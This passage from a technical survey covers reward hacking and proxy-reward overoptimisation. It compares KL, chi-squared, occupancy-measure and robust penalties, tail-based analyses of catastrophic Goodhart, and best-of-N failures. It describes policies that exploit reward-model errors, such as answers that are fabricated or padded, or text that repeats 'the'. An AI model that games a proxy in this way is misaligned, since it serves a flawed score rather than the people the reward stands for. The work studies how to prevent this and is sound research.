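Developers usually penalise the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each situation instead. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulator in which a policy doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. A policy trained on the proxy may give only slightly less insulin at each step, so its action probabilities stay close to those of the reference policy. But the small shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure reflects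 this change because it includes glucose levels as well as doses.

They also prove that for any correlation below 1, and for any penalty on action probabilities from a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, there is a task where some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. In their construction, the reference policy has a small probability at each step of leaving a good situation that can't be re-entered. When γ = 0.99, that probability is 1% under the reference policy and 2% under the harmful one. The KL divergence between their action probabilities in the good situation is about 0.004, but the harmful policy spends a third less discounted time there.

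For a chatbot that answers a prompt once, the two kinds of divergence are equal, because the policy doesn't affect which prompt it receives. They differ when a model acts over several turns or uses tools whose results depend on its earlier actions.

### Experiments with the penalty

The theorem suggests training a policy to maximise proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_r√(1 − ρ²), so a proxy with a higher correlation ρ needs a smaller penalty. Nobody can compute χ² directly in long tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a discriminator network to tell the new policy's situation-action pairs from the reference policy's. The network's output approximates the log ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures.

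They compared this penalty with alternatives in the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator and a chatbot. The pandemic policy sets the lockdown level, and its proxy leaves out the political cost. For the chatbot, the proxy is a small reward model and the true reward is a larger one. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands. Higher is better.

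| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
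| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tried |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every environment. The choice between penalising actions and penalising occupancy mattered most in the glucose simulator. Penalties on actions left the patient no better off there than under the reference policy, while penalties on occupancy recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, every method fell far short of training on the true reward.

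The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared did better in each occupancy comparison in the table, but by small margins. In the chatbot setting, the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. When the penalty covered only the situations a policy visits, and not its actions, KL did better in the pandemic simulator (−10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared).

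Each figure also comes from the best of several penalty weights, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose a weight this way. The results therefore show that a good penalty weight exists, but they are weaker evidence about whether the theorem's formula for λ would give such a weight.

### Training against the worst possible true reward

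A correlation of 0.6 is compatible with many true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They find that worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but a split like the one above leads to the same place. This time, split the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder u with variance 1:

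J̃ = ρr̃ + √(1 − ρ²) · u.

Write z for the proxy gain in standard units, Δr/σ_r. The factor by which the new policy multiplies each answer's probability, minus 1, also splits into z · r̃ and a part uncorrelated with r̃, whose variance is χ² − z². Only this second part can interact with u, so

ΔJ/σ_J ≥ ρz − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − z²).

This bound is an equality when u is exactly opposed to the second part. Some true reward with the measured correlation meets that condition, so ρ, z and χ² alone cannot give a better guarantee. Both bounds cross zero where ρ² + k² = 1, but the new one is tighter elsewhere. In the example, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.073 at β = 0.35, where the actual gain is 0.075, and a loss of at most 0.545 at β = 1, where the actual loss is 0.542.

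The worst reward that the correlation permits for the tilt at β = 1 gives the brief, full, evasive and fabricated answers 1.04, 1.97, −0.05 and −1.99. The example's true reward is almost the same, at 1, 2, 0 and −2. The correlation also permits a gain of 2.10, if the rare fourth answer were excellent and worth about 8.5. Both cases are consistent with the correlation measured on ordinary answers, and a worst-case method is designed for the bad one.

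The best worst-case policy for the example multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to its proxy score, which gives 43% brief answers, 52% full ones, 4% fabrications and no evasions. One round of imitating successful answers produced the same policy earlier. Because its factors are linear in the score, χ² equals z² and the uncertain term vanishes, so the policy gains 0.31 under any true reward with the same covariance. The penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, at the theorem's λ, leads to 27% brief answers, 66% full ones and 7% fabrications. That policy gains more, 0.36, but the tighter bound guarantees only 0.27. Both policies do far better than the exponential tilt, whose gain never exceeds 0.075, because their factors grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

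Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same tasks and reran the penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues. For each trained policy, they computed the worst-case change in reward relative to the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. Their true-reward scales differ from those in the previous table, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | True reward: reference | Penalty | Robust | Worst-case change: penalty | Robust |
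|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust policies have much better worst cases and roughly similar true rewards, slightly lower on the traffic and chatbot tasks. But every worst-case figure in the table is negative, so the bound didn't guarantee an improvement on any task. The reference policy scores exactly zero on this measure, so the best worst-case policy must score at least zero. Training therefore failed to find that policy, even though it did raise the true reward.

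A second version of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows which feature a policy is most vulnerable on. This version achieved the best true reward in the pandemic simulator, −9.9, but its worst-case advantage shrank when the true reward used features missing from training.

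Most of the extra computing time comes from training the discriminator. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained it too little, so it failed to flag situations that the reference policy never visits, where the worst reward has no lower limit. Training it properly raised the total time on one graphics card from 5 hours to 10 in traffic, from 14 to 19 in the pandemic simulator and from 7 to 37 in glucose. The worst-case step has a formula and adds almost no time. The chatbot needs no discriminator because a language model's probabilities for its own answers are available.

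The results depend heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, the true reward was −750 at an assumed correlation of 0.3, but −1,428 at 0.1 and −1,337 at 0.9, both worse than the reference policy. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the reference policy scores 5.96. The robust policy scored 8.24 there at an assumed correlation of 0.4, but less than 0.4 when the assumed correlation was 0.1 or 0.9. If the assumed correlation is too high, training relies on the proxy even where it is wrong. If it is too low, the policy should in theory stay close to the reference, so the poor results at 0.1 suggest that the optimisation was unstable.

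### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the disagreement between two rewards without using a reference policy. They treat each reward as a vector with one coordinate for each situation-action pair, and remove the part that no policy can influence, such as a constant added to every score. The angle θ between the resulting vectors is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

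Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy r, and optimisation moves from policy A to policy B. Some reward within that angle prefers A to B if and only if

(proxy gain from A to B) / (distance from A to B) < sin θ · ‖r‖,

where the distance is the ordinary length of the difference between the occupancy measures, and ‖r‖ is the length of the proxy vector. In other words, a step is safe if the angle between the step and the proxy, added to θ, is at most 90°.

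The earlier proxy that overrated the full answer scored the four answers 1, 5, 0 and −2. Its angle to the true reward is about 22°, so the threshold is 1.90. Moving from always answering briefly to always answering fully raises the proxy by 4 over a distance of 1.41. That ratio of 2.83 is above the threshold, so the move cannot lower any true reward within 22° of the proxy. Moving from always answering briefly to a policy that answers fully 40% of the time and evades otherwise raises the proxy by 1 over a distance of 1.23. That ratio of 0.81 is below the threshold, and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.8.

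The correlation condition ρ² + k² > 1 also requires two angles to add up to less than 90°, one between the rewards and one between the proxy and the change in policy. But a correlation weights each answer by how often the reference policy gives it, while Karwowski and colleagues weight all pairs equally. With equal weights, the original four-answer proxy and the true reward are 129° apart, since the fabrication counts as much as the brief answer. Because this angle is above 90°, the test would forbid any optimisation. This protects against the fabrication but gives up the gains that a mild tilt or best-of-6 would have made.

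The angle also explains why the true reward often rises and then falls. Average reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that increases the proxy as steeply as possible first moves straight along the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. Eventually it reaches a face, for example because some action's probability has fallen to zero. It must then move along that face, following only part of the proxy's direction, and the true reward may fall. The proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks with each turn. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first step that fails the test, and prove that this point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path.

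They checked this on grid worlds, random tasks and tree-shaped tasks, with random pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The researchers had constructed both rewards, so they knew the angles. They recommend the rule when avoiding a fall matters more than the lost reward. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may in the worst case do no better than unrestricted optimisation.

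### Where the correlation comes from

The main objection to all these methods is that a developer must estimate ρ or θ, usually from the reference policy's answers, where the dangerous behaviour is rare. In the example, 28% of 128-answer samples contain no fabrication. These samples give an estimated correlation of 1, so √(1 − ρ²) is zero and the guaranteed gain equals the full proxy gain. At β = 1, the bound would guarantee a gain of 0.43 for a policy whose true reward falls by 0.54.

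The bound can be used without knowing the exact correlation ρ, because a value that is too low only makes the bound more cautious. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues always rises with ρ, and the tighter one does so whenever the proxy reward has increased. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, compute a confidence interval for the correlation with the standard Fisher transformation, and use its lower end.

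The interval is computed from the same sample as the correlation, so it can also be wrong when the sample has too few fabrications. If the sample has none, the interval contains only the value 1. A sample of 300 answers contains exactly one fabrication about 15% of the time. If the other answers come up in their usual proportions, the estimated correlation is then 0.84 and the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.81, well above the true 0.60. Fisher's formula assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and data in which one rare answer lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.84 are far from that.

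A safer lower estimate has to account for answers the sample may have missed. If a particular kind of answer does not appear in 299 draws, a developer can be 95% confident that it makes up at most 1% of the output. Suppose the proxy scores answers between 0 and 5, and their true worth lies between −2 and 2. The worst unseen answer then scores 5 and is worth −2. Adding 1% of such answers to the clean sample gives a correlation of 0.60, which is how the example was built. The estimate is only as reliable as the limits on the two rewards, and many reward models have no fixed maximum score.

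A correct ρ isn't enough if the developer takes χ² from the clean sample. At β = 1 that sample gives a χ² of 0.41 instead of 7.73, and with ρ = 0.60 the tighter bound would still imply a gain of 0.15. The remedy is to estimate χ² from the new policy's answers, as the average of π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1. Fabrications make up 28% of those answers, so a few dozen draws would reveal them. For a tilt, a developer can get such draws only by training the policy or by sampling far more answers from the reference policy. Reading the draws would then be enough to expose the problem.

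## Which kinds of reward error each test can see

A correlation of 0.6 under the reference policy fits a proxy with harmless random noise just as well as one with a dangerous rare exploit. To tell these apart, a developer has to assume something about how the proxy goes wrong. Write the proxy as r = J + X, where X is its error. The covariance test then computes

Cov₀(J, r) = Var₀(J) + Cov₀(J, X),

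so a proxy fails only if its error falls steeply enough with quality to outweigh the whole variance of quality.

To see what happens at larger β, group the answers by true reward. The tilt multiplies the probability of quality level j by exp(βj) · w(j) / Z, where

w(j) = E₀[exp(βX) | J = j]

is the average of exp(βX) over reference answers of that quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar extra factor for a proxy that mixes true acceptability with a spurious score, and gives an example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate although the proxy looked predictive beforehand. Expanding the logarithm shows what w depends on:

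log w(j) = β · (average error at quality j) + ½β² · (variance of the error at quality j) + terms in β³ and higher.

The covariance test measures only the average error, which is all that matters at small β. The curvature term M also depends on how the error's variance changes with quality. Rare extreme errors hardly affect either statistic, but they can dominate w at large β.

### Independent noise

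If X is independent of J, the answers that a reward model overrates are no better or worse on average than the rest. The covariance is then Var₀(J), which is positive unless all answers are equally good, so a small tilt raises the true reward. The factor w(j) is the same at every quality level and cancels. The tilt therefore changes the distribution of J exactly as a tilt on J itself would, and the true reward never falls as β increases, provided E₀[exp(βX)] remains finite.

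Noise still wastes optimisation. The KL radius becomes the sum of a part from J and a part from X, so if the error has the same distribution as the true reward, half of the KL comes from selecting for noise. With Gaussian noise of variance s², the average error of the selected answers rises from 0 to βs². Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, reach the same limit by adding random noise to each score before picking the highest of N, which reproduces the tilt when there are many draws. They add the noise mainly to protect the people whose judgements trained the reward model. Under ordinary best-of-N, the average error keeps growing with N. With independent Gaussian noise the true reward rises too, so a widening gap between proxy and true reward is not by itself a sign of harm.

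### Jointly Gaussian rewards

If J and r are jointly normal under the reference policy, with covariance C, the error may depend on quality and the covariance test is still right at every strength. For normal variables, the part of log E₀[exp(βr + tJ)] that involves t is

t · E₀[J] + βtC + ½t²σ_J².

Its derivative at t = 0 is the tilted average of J, so

E_β[J] − E₀[J] = βC

exactly, for every β. The KL radius is ½β²σ², so the gain equals ρσ_J√(2d). This is the forecast of Choi and colleagues with B = 0, because M and the proxy's skewness both vanish. Best-of-N gains ρσ_J times the average maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 1.77 for N = 16. A negative C means harm at every strength.

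The correlation bound is valid here but very conservative. The tilt has χ² = exp(β²σ²) − 1, so with ρ = 0.6 the bound stops guaranteeing a gain at a KL radius of about 0.42. At that radius the true reward has risen by 0.55 standard deviations, and it keeps rising as the radius grows.

A developer can rarely rely on this model, because it assumes that scores far outside the sample follow the same distribution. Scores that look normally distributed among 1,000 answers may depart from that distribution among the best one in a million.

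### A bonus for a feature

Reward models often favour some visible feature φ, such as length, whether or not it makes an answer better. Write r = J + bφ with b > 0. Then

Cov₀(J, r) = Var₀(J) + b · Cov₀(J, φ),
Cov₀(φ, r) = Cov₀(φ, J) + b · Var₀(φ).

The true reward falls at first only if b · Cov₀(J, φ) is below −Var₀(J), which requires a large bonus and a feature that is negatively correlated with true reward. The feature becomes more common at first whenever Cov₀(φ, J) + b · Var₀(φ) is positive. Suppose J and φ both have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.5. If b is below 0.5, optimisation at first makes the feature rarer and answers better. If b is between 0.5 and 2, the feature becomes more common while answers still improve, and if b is above 2, the feature becomes more common and answers get worse. A feature that is positively correlated with true reward becomes more common even when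 b = 0, so longer answers after training do not prove that the proxy has a length bonus.

The test result for J may hold only for weak optimisation. Suppose 45% of answers are one page long and worth 0, 45% are two pages long and worth 1, and 10% are padded to three pages and worth −1. Length has a slight positive covariance with quality, 0.0225, so adding a bonus of 3 points per page to the true reward increases Cov₀(J, r). As β rises from 0, the average true reward climbs from 0.35 to a peak of about 0.44 near β = 0.35, then falls to 0.24 by β = 1 because the padded answers score highest under J.

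Bonuses of this kind persist in good reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality models and found biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence, the writing styles of particular models and the order of answers. They could reduce the simpler biases afterwards with little labelled data. With several features, the covariance is Var₀(J) plus the sum over features of each bonus times its feature's covariance with J. Several bonuses together can therefore reverse the sign even if each is too small to do so alone.

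### Error that depends on quality

In the simplest case where the error depends on J, the proxy understates differences in quality, so r = (1 − a)J + noise, with the noise independent of J. The covariance of r and J is (1 − a) · Var₀(J). Its sign correctly predicts whether tilting raises or lowers expected J at every strength for which the tilt exists, because this is the independent-noise case with J multiplied by 1 − a. Tilting lowers expected J only when a > 1.

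A less obvious danger is error that averages zero at every quality level but varies more among bad answers. The covariance is again Var₀(J), the same as for a perfect proxy. Suppose the error is Gaussian and its variance falls with quality as v₀ − kj. Then w(j) is exp(½β²(v₀ − kj)), and the tilt acts on J with an effective strength of

β · (1 − ½βk).

The true reward peaks at β = 1/k, returns to its starting value at β = 2/k and then falls below it. If J is symmetrically distributed, M equals −kσ_J², so the second-order term in β reveals this eventual decline. The coefficient B instead measures curvature with respect to KL, and it is negative here only if the error has more variance than the true reward. A developer should therefore check M as well as B.

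Best-of-N has the same weakness. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that, with Gaussian error, as N grows the average true reward of the selected response approaches the quality level where the error varies most. Extreme proxy scores are most likely at that level, because at the extremes a wider error matters more than any difference in quality. In their simulations where the error shrank as quality rose, true reward had clearly declined by N = 512 in four of six settings. The largest decline was 1.94 standard deviations of true reward, which left best-of-N worse than random selection. In one failing setting, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

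Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where each answer is right or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. Best-of-2 beats a single draw exactly when a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which here means μ_c > μ_w. But if σ_w > σ_c, wrong answers win at very large N. The turning point is roughly

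N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

When the means differ by 1 and σ_c = 1, N* is about 3,000 for σ_w = 1.25 and about 7 for σ_w = 1.5, though the approximation is crude in the second case. A tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(β(μ_c − μ_w) − ½β²(σ_w² − σ_c²)). That factor falls back to 1 at β = 2(μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w² − σ_c²), which is 3.6 for σ_w = 1.25 and 1.6 for σ_w = 1.5.

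Yano and colleagues also propose an early-stopping method that needs no correctness labels. It fits two normal curves to the scores of the answers drawn so far, treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers, and estimates N* from the fit. It improved accuracy on problems where best-of-N accuracy was declining. But it assumes that correct answers score higher on average, so it would treat a small cluster of high-scoring exploits as the correct answers.

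### A rare exploit

Suppose a fraction q of answers receive an error of h, and their true reward is D below average. All other answers have no error. Then

Cov₀(J, r) = Var₀(J) − h · q · D,

and the proxy passes as long as h is below Var₀(J)/(qD). The fabrication in the four-answer example is an exploit of this kind, and would pass at any score below about 16.6.

Rarity makes an exploit much harder for the covariance test to detect, but has a much smaller effect on how much tilt the exploit needs to dominate. An exploit that occurs with probability q under the reference policy and scores s points above typical answers dominates at roughly β = log(1/q)/s. With s = 20, this is about 0.23 for an exploit that occurs once in 100 answers and 0.69 for one that occurs once in a million. The rarer exploit needs only three times as much tilt, although it takes about 10,000 times as many samples to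 find.

Best-of-N gives much better protection, because it can select an exploit only if one has been sampled. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, the average true reward under best-of-N can differ by at most about Nδ times the range of the true reward. At N = 64, a one-in-a-million exploit changes the average by less than 0.01% of that range. The same result means that a pool of answers can't show what happens when N is larger than the pool.

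### Offsets and distortions

An offset that depends only on the prompt, r = J + c(x), does no harm, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the tilted policy unchanged. But it can mislead a developer who pools prompts. If c(x) is −2 times the prompt's average true reward, the pooled covariance equals the variance of true reward within prompts minus the variance between them. It is then negative whenever true reward varies more between prompts than within them, even though optimisation improves the answers to every prompt. Offsets can also make pooled scores look heavy-tailed when the scores for each prompt aren't. If an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, an offset that depends on the situation can do harm.

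Rescaling the true reward, r = aJ + b with a > 0, produces the same policies at a different β. For any increasing distortion r = f(J), if two independent answers have true rewards J and J′, the product (J − J′)(f(J) − f(J′)) is never negative. Its average is twice the covariance of J and f(J), so that covariance is never negative either. The same argument applies to exp(βf(J)), so the average true reward never falls at any strength β.

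A distortion still changes the optimised policy. Tilting on J itself achieves the highest true reward possible at a given KL radius, so tilting on a curved f generally achieves less. A distortion can also reverse the ranking of policies that the tilt never produces, as the proxy that overrated the full correct answer did.

Distorting a proxy that already contains errors is riskier. For example, raising the fabrication's score turned the covariance negative. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs the proxy orders correctly, is unaffected by such a change. A distortion can also make a mild tail dangerous.

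### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Student's t, lognormal and Pareto distributions are examples. Normal and Laplace distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward X is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any chosen reward level and KL divergence, some policy has a higher average proxy reward and a smaller KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy can be constructed by choosing a high threshold t, giving the answers that score above t a total probability of c/t, and scaling down the rest. The high-scoring answers then add at least about c to the average, while the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)), where P is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm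 grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

For example, let P(X > t) = 1/t³ and c = 5. The average score rises by about 7.5 at both t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, but the KL divergence falls from 0.07 to 0.00014.

Light tails rule this out. By the identity that proves the tilt is optimal, any policy satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ (KL(π‖π₀) + log Z)/β.

If Z is finite for some β > 0, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average proxy reward. When the divergence d is small, that average can rise by only about σ√(2d). The same bound applies to the true reward J if J is light-tailed, so a policy with a divergence of 0.00014 can raise average J by less than 2% of J's standard deviation, while its proxy score rises by 7.5. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They extend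 the result to language models, whose word-by-word choices can reproduce any reweighting of finished answers without increasing the KL divergence.

These theorems show that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds them depends on the training process. To show that it can, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, adjusting the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and made the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The proxy score passed a billion, and the model wrote long runs of "the". Limiting the size of rewards would have prevented this.

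The covariance test isn't valid at any tilt strength here. For every x, E₀[exp(βX)] is at least e^(βx) · P(X > x), which grows without limit as x increases, so exp(βX) has no finite mean for any positive β. If the error is independent of J, the same is true of exp(βr). Z is then infinite, so the tilted policy doesn't exist and the penalised objective has no maximum. The covariance may still be finite and equal to Var₀(J), which looks reassuring, but it can't be the initial slope of E[J] along the tilt because there are no tilted policies. Shapira and colleagues' theorem that a positive covariance predicts the direction of change up to some β₀ > 0 doesn't apply, because it assumes that the tilted policy exists. The curvature forecast also needs third moments, which may be infinite.

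Real scores have a maximum, because there are only finitely many texts below a given length. But the range of β in which the test is right shrinks as the maximum grows. If an answer scoring near the maximum R has probability 1/R³, it takes over at about β = 3 log(R)/R by the rule for rare exploits. This is 0.14 for R = 100 and 0.02 for R = 1,000.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which is stricter, rules out unbounded proxy gains for a broad class of reward tails. The Rényi penalty replaces the exponential factor with a power of the reward, which grows more slowly. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), so this result is related to the chi-squared bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. If the proxy's standard deviation σ is finite, its average gain cannot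 exceed σ√χ² for any policy.

### What an extreme score says about quality

The best-of-N policy always exists, but the tails of the reward error affect it too. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward J and has density f. Given that an answer scored s, the probability that its true reward is j is proportional to the reference probability of j times f(s − j). For Gaussian error, the factor f(s − j) favours high j more and more strongly as s grows. For Laplace error of scale b, it becomes proportional to exp(j/b), so even the most extreme score shifts the distribution of true reward no further than an exponential tilt of strength 1/b would. For power-law error, the factor approaches the same value for every j, so in the limit an extreme score gives no information about true reward.

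Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding limits for a true reward with a maximum. As N grows, the average true reward rises to its maximum under Gaussian error and levels off under Laplace error. Under heavy-tailed error it returns to the reference average, though it can rise first. In their simulations with Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the average true reward rose and then fell at every correlation they tried. At higher correlations, the decline came later and was smaller. At 30 degrees of freedom, no decline was visible up to N = 512, although in theory one comes eventually. Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation up to N = 65,536, and with lognormal or Student-t errors the decline usually began between 100 and 1,000 draws.

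Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting at random among answers that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the true reward returns to its average if the independent error has a much heavier tail than J. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and J has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit. They prove the same result for a tilt with independent light-tailed error as the KL penalty vanishes. The proof works for errors such as Gaussian noise, where the tilt exists at every strength. With Laplace noise of scale b, Z becomes infinite at β = 1/b, so the tilt no longer exists.

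### Why the reassuring theorems need independence

Without independence, w(j) can fall faster than exp(βj) rises. Kwa and colleagues show that a weaker condition, error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every quality level, doesn't guarantee that the true reward grows without limit. In their example, J is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when J is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Extreme scores need large errors, which occur only when J is between −1 and 1, so the true reward stays bounded.

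They give the limit under an ever-higher threshold as 0, but it should be 1. All answers between −1 and 1 have equally wide noise, so an extreme score still favours the best of them. Under the tilt, the average true reward stays between about 0.40 and 0.50 from β = 0.5 to β = 2, whereas with independent noise it would rise from 0.5 to 2. Neither local statistic shows this problem. The covariance is 1, the same as for a perfect proxy, and both M and B are zero by symmetry. If the noise affected only answers between −2 and −1, the covariance would still be 1, but the limit would be −1, which is worse than random selection. M would then be negative, which would reveal the problem.

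If better answers receive scores at least as high as those of worse answers at every quantile, the true reward never falls at any β for which the tilt exists. This condition is weaker than independence, and it extends the quantile comparison of two groups of answers to every quality level. It suffices because E₀[exp(βr) | J = j] then never falls as j rises. The same argument covers best-of-N.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between reward error and true quality explains why Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even though measured reward models seemed light-tailed. Answers that a reward model overrates may have features that make them bad. Alternatively, they suggest, better searches might find heavy tails in public reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails.

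### What measurements of tails have found

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's on random tokens was ambiguous. They then used a method for attacking language models to search for high-scoring text. A policy that gave the best text they found in 1% of its responses and otherwise behaved normally would gain less than 0.03 in average score, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is good evidence that neither model's scores were heavy-tailed on the text they tested. But they measured the scores, not the errors, and much larger reward models have since replaced these two.

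Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that the study fitted no tail distribution and did not check whether its estimates were stable across thresholds. Zhou tested toxicity scores, not reward models, but the lessons apply to reward models too. The tail index is positive for a power-law tail, zero for an exponential one and negative for a bounded one. Adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change its index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 scores beyond the threshold, or about 31,400 in total if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Scores limited to the range from 0 to 1 gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which suggests a very heavy tail. After Zhou converted them to log-odds and used a higher threshold, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative.

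A tail index of zero does not rule out a heavy tail in the sense of Kwa and colleagues. If X is lognormal, its tail index is zero, but exp(βX) has no finite mean. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy" differently, for prompts with many answers near the maximum score. It estimates a tail for each prompt after normalising scores to the range from 0 to 1, and those estimates don't bear on catastrophic Goodhart.

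Gui and colleagues label answers as correct or not and compute the tail excess, which is the average true reward among the highest-scoring answers minus the overall average. This avoids estimating the shape of the score distribution. Using public data with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, they examined 65 combinations of 13 reward models and 5 tasks. The excess in the top eighth of scores was negative for six combinations, all on a programming benchmark. In one of the six, which used the reward model Eurus, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

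One of those three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, apparently the one that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed. So a light tail doesn't show that the highest-scoring answers are good. Across all 65 combinations, the spread of the top scores was no use for predicting where limiting N would help. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, while the tail excess scored 0.98 and ranking accuracy scored 0.97.

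Yano and colleagues report a less reassuring result. They used six reward models near the top of a public ranking to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. Under their Gaussian model, this implies that accuracy eventually declines as N grows, which they take as evidence that reward hacking is frequent. Both findings can be true, because a test with 32 answers can't detect a decline that begins at N = 500. Greater variance also doesn't prove that wrong answers have higher top scores, since the extra spread may come from very low scores.

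### Which statistics to trust for which errors

The table assumes exact statistics, computed within each prompt. "Reliable" means a favourable result holds at every optimisation strength, though the correlation bound may be too cautious to guarantee anything. "Weak only" means it holds only for weak optimisation, and "blind" means a proxy can pass even though a weak tilt already does harm or does not exist. Ranking accuracy is blind to a bonus or an exploit that raises a few scores enormously, because it counts pairs and ignores the size of score differences. All four statistics are blind to exploits and heavy tails if the sample contains none of the rare answers that cause them.

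| Reward error | Covariance | Curvature | Correlation bound | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, light-tailed noise | reliable | weak only | reliable | reliable |
| Jointly Gaussian rewards | reliable | reliable | reliable | reliable |
| Bonus for a feature | weak only | weak only | reliable | blind |
| Noise that is wider for bad answers | weak only | weak only | reliable | weak only |
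| Rare exploit | weak only | weak only | reliable | blind |
| Offset that depends only on the prompt | reliable | weak only | reliable | reliable |
| Increasing distortion of the true reward | reliable | weak only | reliable | reliable |
| Heavy-tailed error | blind | blind | reliable if variances are finite | blind |

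## Ranking accuracy and what training does with errors

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which it scores the preferred answer above every rejected one. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and one or more rejected answers. The measure is popular because it requires only people's choices between answers, not a numerical value for the true reward.

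### What counting pairs leaves out

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution of answer pairs, and the choice of distribution can greatly affect the result. In the four-answer example, the proxy ranks three of the six possible pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 50% on a test set that contains each pair once. If a developer draws pairs at random from the reference policy and discards ties, accuracy is 97%, because few of those pairs include the fabrication.

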